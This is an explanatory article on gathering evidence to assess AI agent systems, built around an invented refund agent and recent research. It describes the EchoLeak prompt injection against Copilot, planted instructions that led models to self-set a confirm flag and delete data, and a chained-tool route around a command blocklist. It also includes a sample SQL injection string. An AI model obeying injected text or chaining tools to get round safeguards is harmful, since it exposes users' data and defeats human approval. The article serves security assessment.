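# Evidence for assessing an AI agent system: source code, deployment configuration, behaviour traces and governance records

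## What is being judged, and what can serve as evidence

An AI agent system combines a language model with software, data and people so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An assessor judges the system's behaviour using evidence from its source code, the configuration it runs under, the traces of its runs, and the records of human decisions about it. The assessor may be an engineer at the company that runs the system, an outside auditor, a regulator, or an investigator working after something has gone wrong.

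OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, tools and instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also lists memory, and planning and reasoning, according to Mondaq's summary. Both lists cover only the agent's parts, but an assessor also needs to consider people, because the customer who writes in, the supervisor who approves a payment and the engineer who sets the permissions all affect what happens. The term "agent system" therefore covers the people who instruct the agent as well as its parts.

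### One run of a refund agent

An invented online shop has an agent that reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop's one firm rule is that a person must approve any refund above $200.

A customer writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The email goes first to the scaffold, the ordinary program code that feeds the model its inputs and carries out the actions it requests. The scaffold assembles one long text that starts with the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions for every task. Descriptions of the available tools, the customer's email (the user request), and a note from memory follow. Memory keeps information from one run to the next, and this note is about a damaged parcel the same customer received in March.

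The model takes in this text and produces more text. It has no direct access to the shop's accounts. Its first output is a request to use a tool, which is a function that lets it read or change something outside itself. This tool looks up an order. The scaffold runs the function, which queries the order database, and appends the result to the text: $340 paid, delivered on Tuesday. The database is one of the system's integrations with outside services. A developer might connect it using an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

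The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a request to refund $340. The scaffold compares the amount with the limit, pauses, and shows the case to a supervisor, who presses "approve". The scaffold calls the payment service only after this approval. The model then drafts a reply to the customer and requests no more tools, and the run ends. OpenAI describes the same loop in general terms and advises developers to rate each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, so that a high rating can trigger a pause like the one before the refund. A run's trace is the time-ordered record of the whole run. If the model writes out its working before it acts, that text is called a reasoning trace.

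The rule that refunds above $200 need approval may exist in up to three places: a written refund policy, a sentence in the system prompt, and a check in the scaffold's code. The policy binds staff but has no effect on the software until somebody implements it, so the program may pay these refunds without the approval that the policy requires. The sentence in the prompt makes the model more likely to seek approval, but the model can still request the payment directly. The check in the code stops unapproved payments if every route to the payment service runs through it.

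### Five judgements that people run together

Someone who asks whether an agent handles refunds safely could mean any of several questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

What the agent *could* do depends on its tools, its permissions and the paths through its code. If the payment credential has no upper limit and one forgotten route skips the check, the agent could refund $5,000 without approval, even if it never has. An assessor can find this out before the agent runs. A long history without such a refund is only weak evidence that the agent couldn't make one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, distinguishes what an agent could do from what it did. Its scheme has one entry for the tools available by design and another for the tools the agent invoked, and it makes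 the same split for autonomy.

Establishing what the agent *tends* to do means measuring how often it does it, which takes many runs under known conditions, including a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Collections of incidents lack that count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures about agents. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 81, or 24%, involved real harm to somebody. The share rose to 40% when the researchers excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records. Both figures describe what people chose to disclose, and Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to treat either as a failure rate. Similarly, the shop can't judge how often its agent gets refunds wrong from ten complaints without knowing whether the agent handled 200 emails or 200,000.

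To find out what the agent system did on one occasion, an assessor needs the trace. Neither the code nor a 99% success rate in testing can establish whether the supervisor saw the coffee-machine case before the money was sent.

Determining whether the agent *broke a rule* requires both the trace and the rule as it was worded that day. Suppose the agent paid two refunds of $150 on one order. Whether that evades the $200 limit depends on what the shop meant by the limit, which no log of the run can show. The log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows a compliance check three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or compliance is undecidable from the record. If the shop's log has no field for approvals, compliance is undecidable for every refund above $200, however many other events the log contains.

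Who or what was *responsible* is the hardest of the five. Nian and colleagues describe a chain from user to agent to skill (a packaged add-on ability) to tool to outside service, perhaps with a human approval in between, and they note that logs often preserve only the last link. For a wrong refund, the candidates include the supervisor who approved it without reading, the engineer who raised the limit, and a customer who planted instructions in an email. The relevant evidence concerns identity and authorship, such as whose credentials the payment used and who last edited the prompt. Even the coarser question of the AI's causal role can be hard to answer. Kumar and colleagues asked whether, in each record, the agent had acted, had been the target, or had only produced output that a person acted on, and they marked the answer as debatable in 113 of the 487 records.

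### From causes to the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most developed attempt to link causes with evidence. It borrows from the study of accidents in aviation and other hazardous industries, where investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's error through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Its version for agents has three kinds of cause.

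System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They come from training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. They include how clearly the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and whether they worked, and what information reached it, including hostile text. Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm. They occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands an input, chooses a poor action, or executes the right action wrongly. Ezell and colleagues define these errors as observable flaws in output and behaviour, and say they do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

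A single failure usually has more than one kind of cause, and the categories overlap. They are still useful because they lead to different repairs by different people. If hidden text in an email triggers a refund, the developer can filter incoming text better, and the shop can stop the agent from acting on mail from unknown senders.

The framework divides evidence into three groups. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model and the scaffold's filters. System documentation and access covers design documents, change logs, exact versions and, for serious cases, the chance to run the system again. Tool information covers what each tool does, its version, its state at the time and its errors. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the full logs for investigators who ask. They also match each type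 of record with the kinds of cause it can help identify. Some of their rows follow, each with an added counterpart from the refund agent.

| Record | In the refund example | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | The customer's email | No | Yes | No |
| Scaffold component logs | Result of the $200 check | Yes | No | No |
| System documents and change logs | An edit to the check last week | Yes | No | No |
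| Tool errors and limitations | Order database timed out | No | Yes | No |
| Model reasoning traces | The model's working before the refund request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model responses and actions | The refund request itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the $340 refund went out without approval. Last week's edit may have broken the check, in which case the change log and the scaffold's log will show it. Or the customer may have written "your manager has already approved this", and the model may have treated that as an approval and used a route that skipped the check. An investigator would look for that misreading in the model's reasoning and actions, since the change log wouldn't show it.

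A weakness of the table is that it assesses each record separately. It marks the user's prompt as uninformative about cognitive errors, yet nobody can conclude that the model misread an email without having the email to compare. It also marks the reasoning trace "yes" in every column, although Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The table seems most useful as a list of what to request. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent", and the framework, though reasoned, still needs testing against a body of real cases.

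Pustozerova and colleagues, who write about attacks, would also record every read and write to memory, the chain of delegation, the trust boundaries between components and the messages between agents. The memory log matters even for a simple refund agent. If somebody had slipped a note into its memory in March saying that a certain customer needs no approval, the trace of a run in June would contain the note but would not show who wrote it.

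### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to one case, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that draws on a company's email, documents and chats. Researchers at the firm Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. An attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot takes in the email along with other material, follows the instructions, collects internal data and sends it to the attacker, even if the employee clicks on nothing in the message. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in an email, web page or tool result as an instruction.

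The official description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, is a single sentence stating that an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. According to the attached scores, the attack needed no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US standards agency NIST at 7.5, mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. The field for the affected version contains only a dash. The entry also lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so outsiders have no old copy to examine. The classification has changed too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy from that summer, lists the flaw under command injection, while the current entry lists it under a broader class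 of injection flaws.

This evidence shows what Copilot could do, but it is less certain whether Copilot ever did so to a real victim. Microsoft told *Fortune* that its customers were unaffected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, was more cautious, telling Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. Kumar and colleagues code the event as a demonstrated capability with no documented harm.

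Customers' own logs of what Copilot read and what then left the company could settle the matter. Microsoft's current documentation describes an audit record that lists each file or email Copilot accessed, with a flag for any injection it detected. An email containing an undetected injection would be marked "false", as a harmless one would. The default retention period is 180 days, according to Microsoft's training material, so under that setting a customer who began searching on the day of disclosure, 11 June 2025, could look back only to mid-December 2024. The catalogue entry gives no date from which Copilot was vulnerable.

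Accounts of the trigger also differ. In Goldman's article, Copilot finds the attacker's message while scanning email in the background, without a user prompt. Kumar and colleagues write that Copilot retrieved the email during an interaction the user had started. The difference affects how exposed a company was, because in the second account the attack works only once an employee asks Copilot a question. A trace with timestamps for the user's question, the retrieval of the email and the outgoing request would resolve the disagreement.

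Ezell and colleagues give two possible reasons why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. The reasoning trace is the record to ask for, though it might not be conclusive. Ezell and colleagues can also say that the scaffold neither filtered the incoming instructions nor blocked the outgoing data, but they cannot say how those defences failed because their design is not public. Logs from each filter would show where the email got through.

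Microsoft declared the problem fully addressed in its advisory. But according to Gruss in Goldman's article, Microsoft had attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, so an assessor who took the April fix as final would have been wrong. An assessor checking the repair lacks the change log for the defences and, more usefully, access to the patched system, which would let them repeat the attack with many variations of the email. Running the same trials on the old version would show how often the attack worked, which is not in any public source.

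Responsibility is the only question on which the public evidence leans fairly clearly one way. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, and Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers without asking customers to do anything. Both facts suggest that the fault lay more in the product than in how customers had set it up. To test this for a particular company, an investigator would need its Copilot settings from before the fix.

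## Source code and tool definitions

Outsiders could not explain how Copilot's filters had failed because its code is not public. An assessor who has an agent's code can use static analysis, which means examining code or configuration without running it, to answer some questions before the agent has run. A person can do this by reading, and programs called scanners can do it across thousands of files.

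The refund agent's code determines which actions it can take. If its tools can only look up orders, issue refunds and draft replies, no customer email can make it delete an order. If it also had a tool that runs shell commands, an email might be able to, because the agent could then do anything its account on the server is permitted to do.

The code also shows whether the agent's loop has a limit. A loop that runs until the model stops requesting tools may never end, whereas one limited to 20 rounds stops there whatever the model outputs. The assessor still has to check whether the limit applies to the right quantity, because 20 rounds with a $150 refund in each would pay out $3,000 without triggering the shop's approval rule.

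Safeguards need closer reading, because code can contain a check that the model can satisfy by itself. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that refuse to delete anything unless the request includes `confirm=true`. The model writes the request, so it can set this flag without asking anyone. Yao and colleagues tested this on a small server that stored notes, with an instruction to delete an extra note planted in the list of notes. In one version the planted text did not mention the flag, yet models set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. An assessor who searched the code for "confirm" would have counted the flag as an approval step, although no person is involved.

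### Following a value through a tool

Many flaws in agent tools follow one pattern: text that an outsider can influence reaches an operation that can do harm. Taint tracking is a way of finding such paths. The analyst or scanner marks the outsider's text as tainted and follows it through the code. The refund agent's order lookup might look like this:

```python
@tool
def find_order(order_id: str):
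    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The `@tool` line makes the function available to the model, which fills in `order_id` after reading the customer's email. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that would check this function in four stages. It first identifies sources, the places where untrusted values enter. Function parameters count as sources, so `order_id` is tainted. It then builds a graph of how values move. The code joins `order_id` to other text to make `query`, so `query` is tainted too. Third, it looks for a sanitiser, a step that makes the value harmless, and finds none. Finally, it searches the graph for a path from a tainted value to a sink, which is any operation on its list of dangerous ones. `cursor.execute`, which sends the query to the database, is on that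 list, so the scanner reports the line.

A customer could exploit the flaw by giving the order number as `x' OR '1'='1`. The database would then receive a condition that is true of every row, and the tool would return every customer's orders. The usual fix is to send the order number separately from the query, so the database treats it purely as data.

Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 in ordinary code. If the scanner detects a sanitiser, it multiplies the score by 0.20, and it suppresses any finding that scores below 0.30. It counts a check on a value's type as a sanitiser. The malicious order number in the example is valid text and would pass such a check, yet the check would lower the finding's score to 0.18. Under these rules, Agent Audit could therefore suppress a real flaw because of a check that does nothing to prevent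 it.

Most publicly reported flaws in MCP servers are taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers and classed 43 of them (81%) as taint-style. In 27 cases, the sensitive operation was a system command. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that most of its 24 validated cases involved command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) or remote code execution. These figures cover only flaws that people looked for and reported, so other kinds may be more common than they appear.

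An assessor has to read the sanitiser too, as one of the 53 cases shows. A server called Markdownify had a tool that fetched a web page and converted it to plain formatted text. The tool checked only that the address was not empty, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from the server's own internal network. The developer added a filter for private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that there were known ways around it. Of the 41 repairs that Shi, Fu and colleagues could examine, four left the flaw exploitable.

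### What a scanner's finding is worth

Besides taint tracking, Agent Audit's 57 rules cover passwords left in files, prompts that include unchecked user text, and MCP configuration files that grant too much access. Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40, a recall of 95%, and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, had recalls of 24% and 30% with no false alarms, though Bandit's figure is based on only 37 of the 42 vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and ten of its vulnerabilities are in MCP configurations, which Semgrep and Bandit have no rules for. The comparison therefore reflects the coverage of the rules more than the quality of the analysis.

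The analysis follows a value only within one function, so the scanner would lose track of the value if the order lookup built its query in a helper function. Helper functions are common. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced a sample of 668 tools through their repositories and found that 64% called at least one other local function.

Nian and colleagues, who include all three developers of the scanner Agent Audit, report that it produced 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Generative Agents, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It rated 269 (44%) as critical, and 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it. Agent Audit scores confidence separately from severity, and only 134 findings fell in the highest confidence tier.

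These findings are weaknesses in the code rather than observed failures. The order lookup would leak data only if a hostile customer sent a crafted order number, the model copied it unchanged into the request, and the database account had access to other customers' orders. The scanner checks none of these conditions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that static findings do not prove a violation will occur at runtime, but they also call their count a conservative lower bound on the security gaps, which seems too strong for findings nobody has confirmed. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Agent Audit with their own rival tool on two other agents. Manual checks confirmed none of Agent Audit's findings for one agent and three for the other. The many false positives included dummy keys in test files.

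Zha and colleagues handle the problem better by separating three grades. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, labels a suspicious code path as a candidate. The candidate becomes a reported finding once a language model has written a plausible attack for it, and a confirmed finding once a human analyst has made the attack work in an isolated machine. Across 100 MCP servers, the analysts confirmed 124 of SCAN-MCP's 150 reports and, under the same procedure, 27 of Semgrep's 141. Some unconfirmed reports may still be correct, because some attacks needed a login or storage service that the analysts lacked.

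SCAN-MCP's filters improve precision but also discard genuine flaws. With the filters off, it produced 519 reports, of which the analysts confirmed 168, so the filters had discarded 44 genuine flaws along with several hundred false alarms. A short or empty report is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe. The analysts confirmed findings by calling the tools directly, which shows that the calls do harm but not whether a model would ever make them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests recording tool arguments, memory writes and permission decisions during representative runs, then using those records to rank the static findings.

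### Descriptions that do not match the code

Every MCP tool comes with a name, a list of the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The model receives these but not the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how often the description does not match the code. They count a tool as inconsistent if its code implements different functions from those described, or has effects that the description omits. They divide the mismatches into seven types, which the table illustrates with a file-search tool.

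| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | Searches local files | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Searches local files | Indexes the whole disk first |
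| Undeclared change of state | Searches local files | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared data flow | Searches local files | Uploads the search terms |

DCIChecker first gathers the code behind each tool: the main function, the helper functions it calls up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one prompt whether the tool's description and code are consistent, and in another whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even if only over the type of mismatch, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons and decide.

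The model's results depended heavily on how the question was worded. On 400 real, human-labelled pairs, it found only 47% of the inconsistencies when asked to verify consistency. When asked to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it reported were false. The combined procedure reached 96.0% precision and 97.5% recall. An assessor who asks a language model to review code should expect the same bias, and asking the question both ways is a precaution that takes little effort.

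Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran the checker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.9% of the total and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description to compare. Flagged tools appeared in 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases. Three quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's main function, and overclaiming was the most common type at 35%. The remaining quarter were undeclared side effects.

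The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection. The test used 400 pairs from the checker's output, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had not, and people found five inconsistencies among the unflagged pairs. The full collection had about eight unflagged pairs for every flagged one. If inconsistencies were as common among those unflagged pairs, the checker would have missed some 380 cases, its recall would be nearer 83%, and about 13% of described tools would be inconsistent. Five errors are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that the 11.2% figure is somewhat low.

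Some mismatches between a tool's description and its code are serious. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploads them to an outside company. According to its description, a trading tool requires the user's explicit approval before sending each order to the exchange, but its code submits the order immediately. The trading tool's author may have expected the application that runs the agent to request approval. Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a mapping server who skip their own confirmation step for that reason. An assessor can't tell from the server's code whether the application does request approval.

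Such mismatches matter because the model chooses tools by their descriptions. Shi, Fu and colleagues measured this influence by changing the descriptions but not the servers' code. They gave GPT-4o 792 prompts designed to exploit vulnerable tools, and attacks succeeded in 57% of trials. Adding a warning about each tool's specific weakness to its description cut the rate to 7%, and a warning about the wrong weakness cut it to 10%. The model responded to the warnings whether or not they were accurate, so a false assurance of safety could presumably mislead it just as easily.

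Tool descriptions also matter for the assessment because a busy assessor may read nothing else. Even accurate descriptions contain little about security. Of the 1,856 that Shi, Fu and colleagues collected from 100 popular servers, 65% gave only the tool's basic function and 7% mentioned any security restriction. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested a method for judging MCP tools without their code. Human evaluators given the same descriptions were less likely to agree with its predictions about whether a tool sanitised its input, because that depends on code that was not available to them or the method.

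Tools can also carry standard annotations, such as a read-only or destructive label, but these are a poor substitute for the code. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that 26% had no annotations. A tool may also have stronger internal protections than annotations can express. A "destructive" label has an effect only if another program acts on it. Yao and colleagues read the code of 41 applications and development kits that connect models to MCP servers and found that the label had no effect in 39 of them.

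### What the code leaves out

An assessor can't determine from the code how often a model will attempt an action. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with the planted instruction, GPT-4o-mini deleted the extra note in 215 of 240 runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did, although the servers and surrounding software were the same. The result of an attempt was predictable from the code, and all 180 attempts at the planted deletion succeeded where the server had no check.

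The code also doesn't show the order in which a model will use its tools. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can have the agent write a script containing `rm` and then run the script, whose name looks harmless. Neither function calls the other, so a scanner that follows function calls finds no connection. SCAN-MCP looks for such chains by asking a language model, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first could supply something the second uses. Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chains it reported on the 100 servers. When they tried the last tool in each chain alone, none of the 19 attacks worked. An assessor who reviewed the tools one at a time could have approved every tool on a dangerous server.

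Some of the relevant code is in outside libraries, which most scanners, including SCAN-MCP, do not examine. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the code of two widely used libraries, the official MCP development kits for Python and TypeScript, with the protocol's written specification. They confirmed 13 missing or faulty checks in one kit and 19 in the other. The Python kit, for example, accepted 1001 for a setting that should lie between 0 and 1. Testing had missed these gaps, as both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, which sends messages to a running server. Reading a server's own repository would not reveal them either, yet all 32 public servers that Sun and colleagues could connect to accepted malformed web addresses that the specification forbids.

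A remote service is harder still to inspect. The refund tool's code contains the request to the payment company, but any refund limit the company sets is on a computer the assessor can't examine. The program in operation may also differ from the published one. The source code of opencode, a coding agent, included support for passing a server's questions to the user, but Yao and colleagues found that the current release did not. Large surveys of repositories usually don't check for such differences. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), a scan of 39,884 MCP repositories did not test deployed servers, which may run other versions with other settings.

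### Showing that a control is missing

These limits matter less when checking whether a control is missing. A single route in the code that reaches the payment service without approval proves that the shop's software does not enforce the rule. The logs may show no approval step only because nobody recorded it, and the agent may ask for approval in a test even if the software doesn't require it.

Yao and colleagues searched 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry for tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models read the code of a sample and recorded what, if anything, had to happen between a request and the action. Human reviewers agreed with the recorded type of confirmation for 58 of the 60 tools they checked. An estimated 90% of the destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

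The reliability of a claim that something is absent depends on how thorough the search was. When Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that their automatic search had missed 83% of the destructive tools, and they corrected the estimate for this. An assessor who relies on a scanner to find all the routes to a payment service could similarly miss some without noticing.

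A server without a check can still be part of a safe system if the application running the model asks the user first, so Yao and colleagues also read the code of the 41 applications and development kits. In a default installation, 32 of them had no approval step. The researchers then paired the sampled destructive tools with the 25 applications, and in 61% of the pairs neither side required a person's approval. Live runs on seven of the 41 matched the reading of the code, apart from the missing opencode feature.

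Code is less conclusive about a control that exists, because an operator can switch it off and a user can choose to allow every request. Conversely, a control that is off in the default installations Yao and colleagues examined may be on in a deployed application. Seven of the 16 development kits include an approval option that is off until a developer turns it on, so the assessor has to check how each application built with one of those seven sets the option.

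## Deployment configuration: permissions, integrations and versions

An agent's deployment configuration consists of the settings it runs under, including any approval option. Two copies of the same agent can behave very differently if their settings differ.

Suppose the shop runs two copies of the refund agent from identical code, one for testing and one for customers. The test copy connects to the payment company's practice service, where a refund moves no money, and the customer copy connects to the real service. If the model requests a $340 refund in both, only the request from the customer copy costs the shop money.

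The tool list determines which actions the model can request. Enabling a tool that sends email could let a hostile customer extract order data from the company. Credentials determine what each tool can access. If the agent's database login can read only the orders table, the flaw in `find_order` leaks other customers' orders. With an administrator's login, it might leak staff passwords as well. The approval switch determines whether a supervisor sees a large refund before or after it is paid. Caps on steps and total daily refunds limit the damage from mistakes but don't prevent them. The model version affects what the agent attempts, so in Yao and colleagues' experiment one model usually followed the planted instruction and another never did.

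### What a snapshot has to contain

A configuration snapshot records these settings as they stood at one moment. One for the refund agent might look like this:

```yaml
taken:         2026-06-03 09:00 UTC, from the running service
code:          refund-agent, commit 4e1b7c2
model:         exact dated version; temperature 0.2
system_prompt: revision 14, sha256 9c41...
tools:
  find_order:   read the orders table only
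  issue_refund: up to $500 per call
  draft_reply:  cannot send
credentials:   orders-readonly, payments-live (refunds only)
approval:      on for issue_refund above $200
limits:        20 steps per run, $3,000 in refunds per day
mcp_servers:   orders-mcp 2.3.1, tool list sha256 77ab...
memory:        copy saved at 09:00
```

Each code after "sha256" is a fingerprint computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes the fingerprint. An assessor can compare fingerprints to confirm that the prompt and the tool descriptions are the same as last month, without rereading the texts. The snapshot lists each credential and what it gives access to, but omits the secret itself.

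An investigator can't match an undated configuration snapshot to a run, and even dated snapshots can miss changes made between them. Suppose a $340 refund went out without approval on 2 June. A snapshot from 3 June shows the approval requirement switched on, but somebody may have switched it on after noticing the problem. Even if a snapshot from 1 June also shows it on, somebody could have turned it off and on again in between. The investigator therefore needs a log of changes as well as the snapshots.

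Finding all the settings can be difficult, and an assessor who searches only for familiar file names could miss a connected server. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that connect models to MCP servers. About 85% kept their list of servers in a file, but the most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 31% of those. Nearly a quarter used a database, sometimes alongside a file. One application, ChatMCP, keeps the list in a file on a desktop computer and in the browser's storage on the web. A few applications took the server's address from the command that started them, which leaves no trace in any configuration file.

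The file can also differ from the settings the program is using. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, collected fault reports from public MCP server projects. In some, the program loaded the wrong settings because a file was in the wrong folder. In one, the application overwrote the user's settings at startup. It is safer to take the snapshot by having the running program list the tools and settings it has loaded, and then to compare that list with the files.

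### Looking for permissions the agent does not need

An agent is over-privileged when it has permissions its task doesn't require. Each unneeded permission adds to the harm that a mistake or a planted instruction could do. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic auditors can find such permissions before an agent runs.

The benchmark divides audits into three "information states", as Zhao and colleagues call them, according to how much of a run has happened. In PRE, the auditor has only the declared configuration and can look for excess permissions. In LIVE, the auditor has a trace that grows step by step and can try to predict failure. In POST, the auditor has the finished trace and can work out whether the run failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault. Separating the states matters because a poor audit score can result from a weak method or from a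 record that contains too little information. The trace tests use a different dataset of 1,162 recorded runs, so their scores aren't comparable with the configuration scores.

The PRE test has 1,187 configurations, each pairing a task or role with the permissions granted for it. Of the 6,734 permissions in total, 2,893 (43%) are labelled as excess, and the auditor has to identify these.

Zhao and colleagues score the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged permissions that are excess) and recall (the share of excess permissions that the auditor flagged). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either measure is low. An auditor that flags every permission has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.43, so its F1 is 0.86 ÷ 1.43, or 0.601, which a method has to beat to be of any use.

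| Auditor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.601 |
| Rule scanner | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.654 |
| Model judge | 0.594 | 0.839 | 0.695 |

The scanner applies five rules to the wording of the task and the names of the permissions. One rule compares the verbs in the task with the level of access, so a task to look things up doesn't justify permission to change them. The scanner's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5,150 of the 6,734 permissions, including about two thirds of those labelled as needed. An operator who removed everything it flagged would break many of the agents. The rule that looks for ways to gain higher privileges was right 81% of the time but found only 1% of the excess permissions.

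The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, so newer models may do better. The judge gave usable answers for 1,182 of the configurations. On those, the scanner scored 0.648 and the judge scored about 0.05 higher (95% interval 0.02 to 0.07). In an earlier version of the benchmark, the judge scored only 0.659 because the scoring program discarded five replies that spelled a permission's name differently, including one for a server with 622 permissions.

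### How the labels affect the scores

The configurations come from six sources, and the scores vary so much between them that the overall figures are hard to interpret.

| Source | Configurations | How a permission came to count as excess | Flag everything | Scanner | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (teams of agents) | 298 | Two models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n (office workflows) | 219 | Two models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
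| MCP servers | 144 | Two models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent (injection tests) | 340 | Tool belonged to the attacker | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 130 | Agent didn't use it in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Synthetic | 56 | Researchers added it | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

The near-perfect scores on InjecAgent don't show that an auditor can judge what a task requires, because every configuration there lists the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. Zhao and colleagues wrote a rule that keeps the first permission and flags the rest, without reading any names. It found all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000. The same rule scored 0.446 on CrewAI and 0.106 on n8n. The synthetic configurations have a similar weakness, because the added permissions differ from the needed ones in superficial ways that the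 scanner's rules already pick up.

On SWE-agent, no method beat flagging every permission. The labels there count a permission as excess if the agent didn't use it in one recorded run, which Zhao and colleagues accept is only a proxy. The refund agent might have a tool for cancelling a duplicate refund and need it once a month, so the tool would look unnecessary in almost every run. An auditor who correctly recognised its purpose would be marked wrong under this labelling, which may partly explain why the judge did worst on this source. Use doesn't prove need either, since an agent may read a whole customer file when the order number would have been enough.

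CrewAI and n8n give the best evidence that the methods work, since Zhao and colleagues found nothing in how the data from these sources was built that explains the gains. But labels from the two labelling models also agreed least on these sources, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Until people have checked a sample of the labels, an assessor should treat a flagged permission as a reason to ask the operator what it is for.

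The configurations also lack some information an assessor would want. They have no field for an approval step, so a refund tool that needs a supervisor's consent looks the same as one that doesn't. They also don't record the deployment's history or limits on what a tool may do. An auditor with a snapshot like the refund agent's would have the approval steps and tool limits, but not the history.

### Published servers and running ones

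A configuration can name a server that doesn't work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers from the official registry that run on the user's own computer and install through npm, a package system. Afsar tried once to start each server and complete the opening exchange of messages (the handshake), without repairs or credentials.

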